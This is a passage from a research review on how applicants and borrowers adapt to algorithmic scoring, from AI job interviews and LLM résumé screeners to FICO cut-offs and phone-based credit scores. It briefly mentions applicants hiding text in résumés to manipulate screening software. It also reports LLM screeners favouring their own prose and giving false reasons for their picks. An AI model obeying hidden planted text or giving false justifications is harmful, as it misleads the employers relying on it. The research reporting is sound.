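Some freelancers experimented to find out what raised their scores, while others did less on the platform. Their choice depended on how much they relied on the platform for income and whether their score had fallen. Gaskell reports that highly rated freelancers who relied on the platform tended to experiment if their score had fallen, and to limit their activity to protect it if it had not. Some freelancers asked clients to deal with them privately, which risked suspension and cost the platform its fee. Those who could afford to leave looked for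 work elsewhere, although no other platform offered the same access to clients.

Freelancers learned little from their experiments. Those who thought they had worked out the formula might find that it had changed or seemed to treat other people differently, and even the most successful could not explain their scores. Rahman (2019), in the doctoral thesis *Invisible cages*, calls this "superstitious reactivity", because people could never check whether their actions made any difference. In related research in the Journal of Management Studies, freelancers said they accepted lower pay in exchange for good reviews, a form of gaming.

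The interviews show that keeping the formula secret made it harder for freelancers both to game their scores and to improve them honestly. Rejected job applicants are usually worse off, since the freelancers could at least see their scores change. Because the interviews covered only one platform, they cannot show how common each response was, or how the same people would have behaved under a published formula.

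### When an AI conducts the interview

The voice interview experiment by Jabarian and Henkel is the best evidence that dealing with an AI can help applicants. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Applicants who passed an initial screening spoke either to a human recruiter or to a voice agent that identified itself as an AI, and some could choose between the two. The recruiters and the AI followed the same interview guide. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, and the applicants knew this.

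Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of the applicants assigned to the AI interviewer and 8.70% of those assigned to a human. Applicants assigned to the AI were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. The firm's recruiters had mostly expected the AI interviews to be worse.

Among people who accepted an offer, those the AI had interviewed were 6% more likely to still be employed after a month, and the 2026 version of the study finds no fall in the productivity of the people hired. If the AI had only made weak applicants sound better, the extra hires should have left sooner or worked less well. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes a possible reason found in the transcripts, which is that the AI covered more of the required topics and applicants spoke more directly, with fewer filler words. Jabarian interprets this as the AI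 drawing out better information about applicants rather than making them sound better.

Some of the higher interview scores may have another cause. Recruiters had conducted the human-led interviews they assessed but had taken no part in the AI-led ones, and people may judge a conversation differently when they were not in it. A month is also a short time in a job. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment research, notes that the evidence comes from one provider, one labour market and one type of job. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG.

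Applicants seemed not to mind the AI. They were as likely to accept an offer and to recommend the firm to a friend as applicants interviewed by a human, and reports of gender discrimination fell from 5.98% to 3.30%. When they had the choice, 78% picked the AI, and their test scores were lower on average than those of applicants who picked a human. But 5% ended the AI interview because they did not want to talk to a machine, and another 7% of interviews had technical problems.

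This experiment cannot show how people behave when an AI judges them, because humans judged everyone in it. In a different experiment, Avery and colleagues varied the judge and the format separately. They invited more than 3,000 applicants to take the next step in the hiring process. Some only had to click a link to confirm their interest, and 85% did so. Of those who had to record answers with no interviewer present, 40% finished. Completion was only about 3 percentage points lower among applicants told that an AI, rather than a human, would evaluate the recording, and chance could explain that difference.

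Applicants were therefore avoiding the recording more than the AI. A live video interview is a fairer comparison with recording than clicking a link, which takes almost no effort. Of the 94 people invited to a live interview, 68% took part. Recording deterred strong applicants as well as weak ones. Among those whose CVs scored in the top tenth, 92% clicked the link to confirm their interest, but only 44% completed a recording. Women were about 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete one.

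In a follow-up survey, 606 people with suitable skills read an invitation to either a recorded or a live interview. They guessed that the employer had invited 35% of applicants to recorded interviews and 21% to live ones, and they rated recorded interviews as less fair. People who thought more applicants had been invited, or who thought the interview was less fair, said they were less likely to complete it. An interview that takes the employer little effort can put people off because it suggests that many others were invited.

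Many applicants may also not complete a long AI interview. In *Better Together* (2025), a study of AI-assisted recruitment, only 1,108 of 4,323 applicants completed a 30-to-40-minute AI-led interview. The study had no group with a shorter or human-led interview, so some of the rest might have dropped out anyway.

### Coaching for AI interviews

Applicants who stay in the process can pay for help. In January 2020, a South Korean consultancy called People & People charged up to 100,000 won (about $86) for a three-hour course on AI interviews, where the advice included smiling with your eyes, according to The Daily Star's *‘Smile with your eyes’*. Such classes were a tiny part of the country's cram school industry, which an estimated eight in ten students have used, but operators said the classes were growing fast. The World Economic Forum (2020) reported that nearly a quarter of the 131 largest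 South Korean companies used AI in hiring or planned to.

The advice to smile made sense for some systems, such as one reviewed by Reuters that counted expressions of "fear" and "joy" in an applicant's face and analysed their choice of words. Smiling would not have helped with the tool that Avery and colleagues tested, which reads only a transcript. Coaches who do not know which system an employer uses are guessing at what will help, as the freelancers were.

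South Korean public bodies have since made practice much cheaper. In 2021 Seoul offered free AI interview practice to 10,000 residents aged 15 to 39 (*Seoul City Offers AI Interview Experience to 10,000 Youths*, Asia Business Daily). The city's Gangbuk district later added a service modelled on company interviews, with game-based tests (*Gangbuk-gu Provides AI Interview Diagnostic Service for Young Job Seekers*, Asia Business Daily). In September 2025 Busan gave school students an AI mock interview that reports on their eye contact, gestures, posture and voice (*Busan Students to Access AI Mock Interview Service from September*, Asia Business Daily). The labour ministry planned to add AI advice on résumés and cover letters by the end of 2026 (Kim, 2026, *South Korea to deploy AI tools on job platform*).

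Kim (2026) reports in *Gen Z's "Building Resumes Without Spending" Trend Gains Momentum* that young job seekers are also replacing consultants with AI services to save money. Money may therefore matter less for basic practice than it did in 2020, but it can still buy personal feedback and the time to use it. Free schemes also exclude some people. A 45-year-old who had lost a job in Seoul, for example, did not qualify for the 2021 offer.

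None of these reports shows that coaching raises people's scores or their ability. If it does raise scores, the people most likely to benefit are those who can pay for it or who live in a city that provides it.

### Telling improvement from display

People who describe themselves as more analytical for an AI assessor change how they appear without changing their abilities, since nobody becomes a more logical thinker in four days. The change may not raise their scores if the AI rewards other traits. An employer can then end up with distorted information even though no applicant has gained an advantage.

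The longer captions were partly for show, but they also took more work, because they often described more of the picture. The voice interviews come closest to a real improvement. They gave recruiters better information, and more applicants ended up in jobs where they stayed, although the interviews didn't make the applicants more skilled.

Coaching and the freelancers' experiments are harder to classify. Either might build real ability, but hour-long studies can detect a change in presentation, not skills that take months to learn. A city with more applicants than free practice places could assign the places by lottery and compare how winners and losers were doing at work a year later.

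## Whether applications still separate strong candidates from weak ones

Employers have to choose whom to hire long before they can see who does well at work. Most start from written applications, which help only if strong candidates tend to send better ones than weak candidates do.

A cover letter can separate strong candidates from weak ones even when nothing in it is difficult to write. Suppose a letter tailored to the job improves an applicant's chances enough to justify half an hour's work. Someone who knows the work can write one in 20 minutes, but someone who doesn't would need an hour to understand the advertisement, so they send a standard letter instead. The tailored letter is then a signal in Spence's sense. It stops being one when a language model lets both applicants send equally specific letters after ten seconds' work.

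### Proposals on Freelancer.com

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this account on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a brief written proposal. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. An LLM graded proposals from 0 to 18 on nine criteria, giving double weight to those about the particular job, such as whether the writer had understood its goal. A proposal copied almost entirely from one of the worker's earlier proposals got no credit for being specific. The site's click records also showed how long each worker took between opening a job post and applying.

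Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the proposals worked much as Spence would predict. Workers who spent longer wrote more specific proposals, and the same worker's proposals were more specific when they spent longer on them. Hired workers with more specific proposals were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. On jobs with bids between $30 and $250, a proposal one standard deviation more specific improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by about $26.

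The average worker had spent only about a minute and a half reading the post and writing the proposal, so there was little effort for an LLM to replace. By spring 2024 the average score had risen from 5.2 to 7.5, and proposals written with the site's own AI tool averaged 11.9. A more specific proposal now helped a worker only about as much as a $15 price cut, and it no longer predicted a five-star rating for the job. The time a worker spent on an application still predicted that rating almost as well as before, but employers cannot see that time.

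Employers also received more applications per job, an average of 29 before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. Galdin and Silbert estimate from clicks that employers seriously considered about 12 of the 29 and 17 of the 63. LinkedIn, which sells recruitment services, reported in 2025 that applications had risen 45% in a year.

The best-known number in the paper is that the ablest workers get hired 19% less often. It comes from a simulation, which the researchers built in three steps:

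1. From bids and effort before ChatGPT, they inferred how able each worker was and how much doing the job would cost that worker.
2. From employers' choices, they inferred how much employers would pay for ability.
3. They ran the same market again without proposals, which left employers only the price and visible facts such as ratings and country.

In the market without proposals, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to need higher pay, which put them at a disadvantage when price mattered more in hiring. The facts employers could still see about workers could not replace the proposals, because they explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Wages fell by 5%. Employers were very slightly better off, because the lower wages more than offset the loss from hiring weaker workers.

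The 19% figure probably overstates what had happened by 2024. In the simulation, proposals are worthless and employers have no new way to judge applicants, but in 2024 employers still gave proposals more than half their earlier value.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied how employers on the same website adapted. In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave workers on its more expensive membership plans a button that writes a cover letter for the job they are viewing. Using about 5 million letters, the researchers compared workers with and without the button, before and after its launch. Using the tool raised the match between a letter's keywords and the job post by 1.31 standard deviations, and workers who had previously written the least tailored letters gained the most.

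Within a month of the launch, the correlation between a well-matched letter and a callback (a private message from the employer) fell by 52%. The drop was larger among employers who had recently hired for the same kind of work. The correlation also fell for letters written without the tool, presumably because employers could not tell which letters were which. Freelancers who still wrote their own letters therefore lost much of the benefit.

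Employers turned to work history instead. The correlation between callbacks and the site's reputation score, which summarises a worker's past jobs there, rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion.

That result weighs against the simulated 19%, but the data end five months after the launch and the researchers call the result preliminary. Total hiring can also stay the same while weaker workers take jobs from stronger ones. If Galdin and Silbert are right that employers can learn so little about ability from visible facts, reputation is a poor replacement for the proposals, and relying on it leaves talented newcomers with almost nothing to show.

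### When writing help improves hiring

An earlier experiment provides contrary evidence. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025), in *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers’ resumes increases hires*, studied nearly half a million jobseekers in an online labour market, some of whom got algorithmic help with their résumés. The help raised their chance of being hired by 8%. The 2023 version of the paper reports that employers' ratings of the people they hired did not change. Ratings of these recruits should have fallen if good writing had been a sign of good work.

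The kind of help probably explains the difference. This tool corrected errors in what people had written about themselves, but did not write replies to job posts for them. Such corrections make it easier for an employer to see what a newcomer can do. On Freelancer.com before ChatGPT, employers paid for proposals that engaged with the particular job, while general qualities such as clear English and a professional tone made no measurable difference. A tool that writes the proposal removes the evidence that the applicant has engaged with the job. Even so, Wiles and colleagues expected writing to lose its value as a signal once writing help was widespread.

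When writing takes little effort, job posts become weaker signals, just as applications do. Wiles and Horton (2025), in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, describe an experiment that offered some employers an AI-written first draft of a job post. These employers were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing, but the number of matches did not rise. The extra posts came from employers who were less serious about hiring, and the posts were more generic. Jobseekers wasted time applying, and their losses per post were six times the time employers saved.

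Together the two experiments cover jobseekers and employers, although neither gave AI to both at once. They suggest that writing help is useful when it makes true information clearer, and harmful when it removes the effort that kept out jobseekers with little to offer or employers with little intention of hiring.

Ordinary employers may never have relied on cover letters as heavily as clients on Freelancer.com did. Economists at Tilburg University gave some jobseekers ChatGPT and asked recruiters from large Dutch companies, including Philips and Rabobank, to evaluate the letters. According to a university newsletter, SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* (2026), ChatGPT improved the letters but not the applicants' chances. The tool mainly polished the generic parts, while the recruiters looked for personal motivation and clear writing.

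### When the reader is also a language model

Human readers may learn to ignore polish, but a language model may favor it, especially when the model itself did the polishing. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) started with 2,245 human-written résumés from before generative AI was common. They had seven LLMs produce new versions of each, then asked the models to choose between versions while holding the quality of the content constant.

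Most of the models strongly preferred their own versions to the human ones, with a bias of 67% to 82% across major models on a measure where zero means no preference. Preferences between different models' texts were less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own text over that of two other models, while GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3-70B showed no consistent preference for their own.

The researchers then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. The gaps were largest in fields such as sales and accounting. Telling the model to ignore who wrote a résumé, or adding the votes of smaller models, reduced the bias by 17% to 63%.

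This advantage depends on some applicants still writing for themselves. If everyone uses AI, the choice of model matters instead. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models each write a cover letter for each of 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, for a total of 5,500 letters. Nine of the models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10 based on the CV alone, the letter alone or both. With four repeats, that came to 414,000 evaluations.

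The scorers largely agreed on which models wrote the best letters. When they saw only the letter, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the average writer for the same candidate, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.44 above. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, scored lowest, at 0.53 below. The other laptop model also did badly. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5-mini scored 0.12 below the average, lower than its predecessor, GPT-4o-mini.

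Most of the advantage disappeared when the scorers also saw the CV. The largest average lead fell from 0.45 points to 0.12, and GPT-4o-mini dropped slightly below the average. For comparison, scorers who saw only CVs rated strong candidates 2.25 points above moderate ones. But the laptop models stayed at the bottom, and self-preference became more noticeable. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own letters an extra 0.22 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its own essentially no extra points.

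Small differences can still decide who makes a shortlist. Pagan and colleagues ranked the 50 candidates for each job by CV, then added letters written by one model for the top 25 and by another for the bottom 25. Even when both groups used the same model, adding letters moved about 2 of the top 25 out of the top half. In the worst pairing, where the top 25 used Llama-3.1-8B and the bottom 25 used DeepSeek V3.2, an average of 1.8 more dropped out. With some scorers and pairings, about 3 more did.

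Their software put the strong candidates in that pairing at a disadvantage, but the result is weaker evidence about poverty than the researchers suggest. They treat the laptop models as the option for people who cannot pay, yet many such people would use a free online chatbot, which runs a larger model. Both laptop models were also very small, so their low rank may reflect their size rather than where they run. Unlike real applicants, the candidates had not chosen the job their letter was for.

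Measurable features of the text, such as readability, length and above all similarity to the job advertisement, explained almost all the variation in scores that the writer's identity could explain. An applicant can benefit without knowing which model an employer uses, because a letter that follows the advertisement closely tends to score well with all of them.

### Whether scores follow qualifications or style

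A scorer that gives higher scores to polished writing might still rank the best-qualified people first. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested this with pairs of résumés in which one person had all the other's qualifications and more. They generated a résumé that met the requirements of each of 186 real job descriptions, then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones. A model could choose either résumé or decline to choose.

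For résumés generated with Claude, the table gives the share of pairs in which each model chose the better-qualified person. Most models did slightly better on résumés generated with Gemini.

| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 97% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 93% | 98% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66% | 84% | 91% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 74% | 86% |
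| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 74% | 73% |

Qualifications clearly affect which candidate a model chooses, and better models choose the stronger one more reliably, so models released since these tests probably do better still. Most mistakes were mild. In the typical model, 93% were refusals to choose, and only 7% were choices of the weaker candidate. Accuracy was about nine percentage points lower on real people's résumés, which are less tidy than generated ones.

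Pairs with identical qualifications were harder. The right answer was to decline to choose, but most models picked a candidate in more than 10% of cases. Some gave false reasons for their choice, such as "better formatting" when the résumés had much the same format. Castleman and colleagues point out that many applicants for competitive jobs are probably similarly qualified, which is where both kinds of error occur.

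How well an AI screener separates strong candidates from weak ones also depends on the kind of judgment the employer requests. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) gave four LLMs 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India and asked for judgments in six forms. Scores from 0 to 100 tracked changes in qualifications better than decisions to shortlist or reject did. For one software job, MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score from 72 to 60 when three required qualifications were missing and raised it to 81 when three preferred ones were added, but it shortlisted every version. When asked to check qualifications one by one, the models identified between 26% (MiniMax-M3) and 87% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) of the missing requirements.

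When the models compared two résumés directly, all four favoured whichever came second, and two of them chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. Applicants cannot prepare for this bias, but employers can reduce it by running each comparison in both orders.

Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, add evidence that substance matters. They work for Malt, a European freelance marketplace, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash score 172,800 combinations of invented freelancers and projects. Skills, experience and reputation affected the scores most, while gender, ethnicity and education had little effect on average. A weighted sum of the freelancers' attributes explained 90% of the variation in scores. But all the profiles followed the website's standard layout, so the study could not test how more attractive writing affects a freelancer's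 score.

In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) made four versions of each of 566 real résumés, changing only a few sentences in the introduction. One version expressed trust in AI, one described using it in a practical way, one did not mention it, and one stressed checking its output and keeping people in charge of decisions.

All seven models preferred each of the other versions to the cautious one. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the practical version's win rate was 72 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Gemini 3 Flash preferred the practical version to the trusting one, so open enthusiasm was not always the best approach. Knowing how to use AI is a real qualification for some jobs, but Mao and colleagues also found a preference for mentioning AI in fields such as cooking and fitness.

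These comparisons exaggerate the effect on an ordinary application because only the introduction differed. When the researchers compared different candidates, differences in qualifications limited the effect. Attitude and style therefore matter most between candidates who are otherwise similar, and there may be many of them when thousands apply.

### What it costs to raise a score

Applicants will work on whatever raises their score most for the least effort, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's comparison of study with coaching predicts. The three qualifications that added 9 points out of 100 for the software engineer might take months to acquire. Switching from the least popular writer model to the most popular one takes seconds, and in the cover-letter experiment it added about 1 point out of 10 when the scorer saw only the letter. The two studies used different models and materials, so their figures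 are not strictly comparable, but the difference in time is so large that an exact comparison is hardly needed.

Asking for a CV makes style less valuable, as the fall from 0.45 to 0.12 shows, but applicants won't necessarily respond by learning new skills. The audits changed what résumés said without changing applicants' abilities, so a model that gives a higher score for listing a database skill will do so whether or not the applicant has it. Employers can discourage false claims by testing the skill later, but they can't check style this way, because a fluent letter that closely follows the advertisement contains nothing false to catch.

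Honest applicants are also under pressure to rewrite their résumés to match the job advertisement. Someone who has the right experience but describes it in different words may rank below someone with less experience who copies the advertisement's vocabulary. In that case, rewriting the résumé corrects the employer's mistake, even though it looks just like gaming.

### Whether applications are becoming more alike

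There is stronger evidence that applications have become less informative than that they have become more alike, even though they should become more alike if everyone works on the same features with the same tools.

Proposals on Freelancer.com varied more in how specific they were after ChatGPT's release, with the standard deviation of their specificity scores rising from 3.0 to 4.6. Part of the reason is that some workers used AI and others did not, but even proposals written with the site's own AI tool varied more than proposals had before. Employers could therefore still tell proposals apart, but they had less reason to care about the differences because they could no longer learn much about the worker from them.

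A score measures how well a proposal fits a job, so two proposals with different scores can still share most of their phrases. Cui and colleagues found that AI helped most the workers whose writing was least tailored, which narrows the gap between workers. Letters that follow the same job post more closely probably also resemble one another more. Neither study tested this directly by comparing the wording of rival applications for the same job before and after ChatGPT.

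In the cover-letter experiment, all 11 models wrote dense, formal prose that scored near the top of the scale for positive tone. But the researchers had asked every model for a persuasive letter of 350 to 400 words and had no human letters for comparison. Pagan and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Awasthi, Rao and Jayagopi on ResumeGenAI, a tool that gives jobseekers feedback from a language model. They say it shows that such feedback pushes applications towards the same structure. A shared structure is the least worrying kind of homogenisation, since standard headings can make it easier to compare what people have done.

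The clearest experimental sign of convergence comes from employers, whose AI-drafted job posts were more generic than the ones they wrote themselves. Generic posts could make applications more alike too, because they give applicants few details to tailor their letters to.

Xu and colleagues warn that applications could converge over the longer term on the style that dominant models prefer, which would become entrenched as applicants who use it keep getting shortlisted. Mao and colleagues extend the idea to opinions and suggest that firms could fill up with people who trust AI. In their simulation, a board of AI-trusting directors approved 87% of flawed proposals, compared with 15% for a sceptical board. The directors were language models instructed to hold these attitudes, so the result is weak evidence about real boards. The suggestion about hiring is more plausible, because applicants already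 describe themselves as more analytical when they expect an AI to assess them and could just as easily leave out their doubts about AI.

### How each side adapts next

Applicants often have to satisfy both a language model that sorts applications and a recruiter who reads the ones that pass. The model may give higher scores to text that resembles its own output, while the recruiter may distrust anything that sounds machine-written. Removing every trace of AI could please the recruiter but lower the score that decides whether the recruiter sees the application.

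Applicants can sensibly start from an AI draft and add relevant information the model doesn't have. Most workers on Freelancer.com who used the AI tool sent its letters with little or no change, but letters that were edited for longer did better. An extra standard deviation of editing time was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of a job offer, about two-thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted applications. This compares applications by the same worker, so the result isn't explained just by better workers editing more. But workers may have edited most carefully when they already knew they suited the job.

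Editing could come to signal an applicant's ability, as letters once did, because someone who understands the job can improve a draft faster than someone who does not. But this will work only while models are bad at imitating skilled editing. Applicants can already ask a model to make a letter sound less like a model wrote it, and a personal anecdote is easy to invent. Some applicants also hide text in their résumés that only software will detect, and some screening systems are easier to manipulate this way than others.

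Vendors have an interest in encouraging all this work. In 2023 ResumeBuilder, which helps people write résumés, published a survey with the headline that three in four jobseekers who used ChatGPT for their résumés got an interview. That is little evidence that ChatGPT helped unless we know how many of them would have got an interview anyway.

Employers can respond by making it harder to apply, as it used to be. Emma Wiles suggested to MIT Sloan that platforms charge employers 10 cents or a dollar to use AI for a job post, to deter those with no real interest in hiring. A similar fee for applicants would reduce the number of applications, but it would be a worse signal than a cover letter used to be, because it would favor richer people rather than people who understood the work.

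Employers can also rely on evidence that a language model cannot produce on request. Work history is the easiest to obtain, and employers on Freelancer.com turned to it within months. But relying on it favours people who already have experience. In the Malt study, having no previous projects on the platform carried one of the largest penalties in the model's scores. Galdin and Silbert suggest short trial contracts, which let employers learn about people by working with them. These give newcomers a chance to show their ability, although someone with a permanent job can rarely leave it for a two-week trial.

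Interviews with a human are the most obvious remedy, since applicants can't prepare every word of their answers, but an employer still has to choose whom to interview. The average pymetrics position gets about 2,400 applications, and a 15-minute conversation with each applicant would take one recruiter about 15 weeks. Unless the employer chooses at random, that choice still depends on the written application.

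## How borrowers and lenders respond to credit scores

A loan application depends much less on the applicant's own words than a job application does. Most of the record behind a credit score comes from other lenders, who report whether the borrower paid them. American lenders have relied on one credit score for about 30 years, including during a financial crisis. No employer has used an AI screener for that long.

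That score is FICO, named after the Fair Isaac Corporation, which wrote the software behind it. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2008) write in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* that Fair Isaac licenses the software to the three companies that keep Americans' credit records, and those companies sell the scores to lenders and consumers. The software ranks people by their chance of credit trouble, from a single missed payment to bankruptcy, in the next two years. Nearly all scores fall between 500 and 800, and a higher score means a lower risk. The inputs include the types of credit people use and how much they owe, but not their income or assets, so losing a job does not immediately change a person's score.

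### How the score became a condition of resale

American mortgage lenders often sell their loans. The buyer pools thousands of mortgages and sells investors a share of the repayments, a process called securitisation. Investors cannot interview the borrowers, so they need a few facts they can compare across all the loans in the pool. Credit scores are well suited to this.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages, warned lenders in the 1990s about borrowers with scores below 620. According to The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis*, the companies' research had linked about half of all defaults to such scores. This shows that low scores are risky, but not that a score of 619 is much riskier than 621.

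According to Bubb and Kaufman's *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, the two companies required lenders to use score cut-offs when deciding how closely to examine an application. The rule then spread because the cut-offs were built into the software lenders used to process applications. Bank examiners also had less to check when a lender used a standard score instead of building its own. By the early 2000s, many lenders treated scores of 619 and 620 differently, though no law required them to.

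### Less checking above the line

Keys and colleagues used the cut-off to test whether lenders become careless about loans they expect to sell. A lender can learn things about an applicant that never reach an investor, such as how secure the applicant's job is. Economists call this soft information, as opposed to hard information such as a score. Soft information costs money to collect, and a lender that will soon sell the loan has less reason to collect it.

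The researchers examined more than a million home loans from 2001 to 2006. Among loans for which borrowers supplied little proof of income, investors bought more than twice as many with credit scores just above 620 as just below it. Borrowers just above 620 were more likely to default within two years, even though they should have been very slightly safer. The difference was 10% to 25% of the average default rate of 5%, or roughly one extra default for every 100 to 200 loans.

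Keys and colleagues think it unlikely that borrowers caused this pattern by pushing their scores over the line. Raising a score takes three to six months, and the gap in defaults returned faster than that after Georgia and New Jersey relaxed their laws against predatory lending. The gap was also missing among borrowers who had fully documented their finances, whose paperwork already proved their income and left lenders less to neglect. Twice as many of these loans were sold above their cut-off of 600 as below it, but there was no significant difference in defaults.

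The paper appeared in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2010 and became a standard explanation of how securitisation had weakened lending. In *Securitization and moral hazard* (2014), Bubb and Kaufman argue that the cut-off cannot show this. Suppose a thorough check costs a lender $200, and would save it an average of $201 on applicants who score 619 and $199 on those who score 620. A sensible lender will check only the first group. More of the second group will then get loans and default on them, even if the lender keeps every loan it makes.

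Bubb and Kaufman's data cover loans that lenders kept as well as loans they sold, while the main data in the earlier study cover only sold loans. At credit scores of both 620 and 660, the number of loans and the default rate jump, but the share of loans sold does not. The jumps also continued in 2008 and 2009, after private buyers had left the market. Bubb and Kaufman also found that the Georgia and New Jersey laws had no effect on the share of loans sold, and they point out that the laws restricted risky lending directly.

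The other side replied that this analysis mixed two separate markets, one for loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and one for loans sold to private buyers. In a companion paper, Bubb and Kaufman (2011) defended combining them because at least 18% of the loans in their main sample had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) still hold that resale weakened screening, but only for subprime loans with little documentation. One objection to this narrower claim is that accepting little documentation is itself a way of checking less.

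Bubb and Kaufman have the better case about what caused the cut-off, but both sides agree that lenders examined people just below it more carefully than people just above it. Lenders used a rule of thumb about a score to decide whether to look further at an applicant, much as employers use a "recommend" label from a hiring model. Bubb and Kaufman even count the closer checks as a success, because they show that large buyers could make lenders check the riskier applicants.

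### Why default models failed

A credit score can stop predicting what it used to predict when lenders check borrowers less, even if no borrower has done anything to change it. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, studied securitised subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006. As lenders sold more of their loans, they had more reason to make loans that looked good on the facts they reported to investors (hard information), even when other facts (soft information) suggested a weaker borrower. An earlier draft of the paper reports that interest rates increasingly depended on hard information. A statistical model built from the early loans predicted too few defaults among the later ones. The errors were worst where soft information mattered most, for example among borrowers with low scores or little documentation.

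In a made-up example, 100 loan applicants have a credit score of 620. Of these, 80 have steady jobs and a 5% chance of default, while 20 have insecure jobs and a 30% chance. A lender that calls employers rejects the 20, and 5% of its borrowers default. A model trained on those loans predicts a 5% default risk for a score of 620. If the lender then stops calling employers and lends to all 100, ten will default, four from the first group and six from the second. The default rate doubles to 10% even though every score is accurate and every applicant told the truth.

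House prices also fell at the end of this period, which made many mortgages harder to repay or refinance. This probably hurt weak borrowers most too, so the pattern of errors fits the explanation but does not prove it.

The same thing could happen in hiring. The vendor pymetrics trained its models on clients' current employees, who had passed whatever interviews and reference checks the client used. An employer that trusted the score enough to drop those checks would be using it to choose recruits who, unlike those employees, had not passed them.

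### What borrowers do when they see their score

Borrowers can respond to a score by paying their bills on time. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) describes an experiment with over 400,000 student loan borrowers, some of whom received messages telling them that they could look up their FICO score. Those who received the messages made fewer late payments, and their scores rose. The average effect was small, but the messages cost little to send. In a survey, people who had received them were less likely to overestimate their scores, so some may have paid more promptly because they learned that their scores were lower than they had thought.

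Reminders do not always improve credit scores. *Nudging Credit Scores in the Field* reports an experiment in Boston in 2013 and 2014 that offered credit advice to taxpayers on low and moderate incomes. A randomly chosen group also received monthly texts with their score range, their financial goal and a reminder to pay on time. In this group, people with middling scores paid more reliably, but their scores did not rise, perhaps because a score recovers more slowly than it falls. Those who started with high scores ended up with lower ones, because more of their debts went to collection agencies. The study's summary does not explain why, but people may relax when a text tells them that their score is already good.

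A borrower can also raise a score by using someone else's payment history. In the United States, a credit card holder can add an authorised user, who may spend on the card but does not owe the debt. The card's history then usually also appears on that user's credit record. Parents do this for children who have no record, and couples do it routinely. Some companies sell places on the accounts of strangers who have paid on time for years, and the buyer never receives a card.

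Fair Isaac announced in 2007 that its next credit score would ignore authorised users, but it reversed the decision the following year. US law requires lenders who consider credit history to count accounts that a married couple both use. Ignoring those accounts would also have hurt people who had paid the household's bills for decades on a card in their spouse's name. Their credit records can look much the same as those of people who paid a company to have them added as authorised users on a stranger's card.

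Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, found more than 50,000 websites containing the phrase "hack your credit score". This suggests that many people want to raise their scores or sell ways to do so. It doesn't show how many of the tricks work, and some of the advice on such sites is just to pay on time.

### Scores built from phone behaviour

Many people in poorer countries have never had a bank loan, so lenders have no repayment record to score. Some lenders instead offer an app that collects data from applicants' phones, such as their calls, texts and movements, and a model turns the data into a score. By one estimate, 27% of Kenyan adults had a loan of this kind outstanding in 2018.

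Making more phone calls is much easier than building up ten years of punctual payments. In 2015 Bloomberg reported that one fraudster used 30 SIM cards over several months to work out a lender's rules, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

The latest version of the paper by Björkegren and colleagues, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), reports an experiment in Kenya that tested a score designed to withstand such behaviour. It puts the theory of strategic classification, in which the scorer plans for people's responses, into practice. The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and gave them an app similar to a lender's. Financial regulations prevented them from making real loans, so the app tried to identify people with high incomes, high intelligence or other traits, and paid them according to its guess. The method has four steps:

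1. **Record normal behaviour.** In weeks when nobody had a reason to change, the app recorded over 1,000 features of how people used their phones. A survey had already established their incomes and other traits.
2. **Measure the cost of faking.** In other weeks, each person received an offer for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The more people responded to a given payment, the cheaper that behaviour was to fake.
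3. **Predict how people would respond to a score.** The researchers used the costs to estimate what each person would do under any set of weights.
4. **Choose the weights.** They picked the weights that would give the smallest errors after everyone had responded.

Take a score with a single feature, such as calls per week. A person normally makes *x*₀ calls, and the score pays β for each call on top of a fixed amount α. Changing the number of calls to *x* costs that person ½*c*(*x* − *x*₀)², so each further change is harder than the last. The person gains most by making

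*x* = *x*₀ + β/*c*

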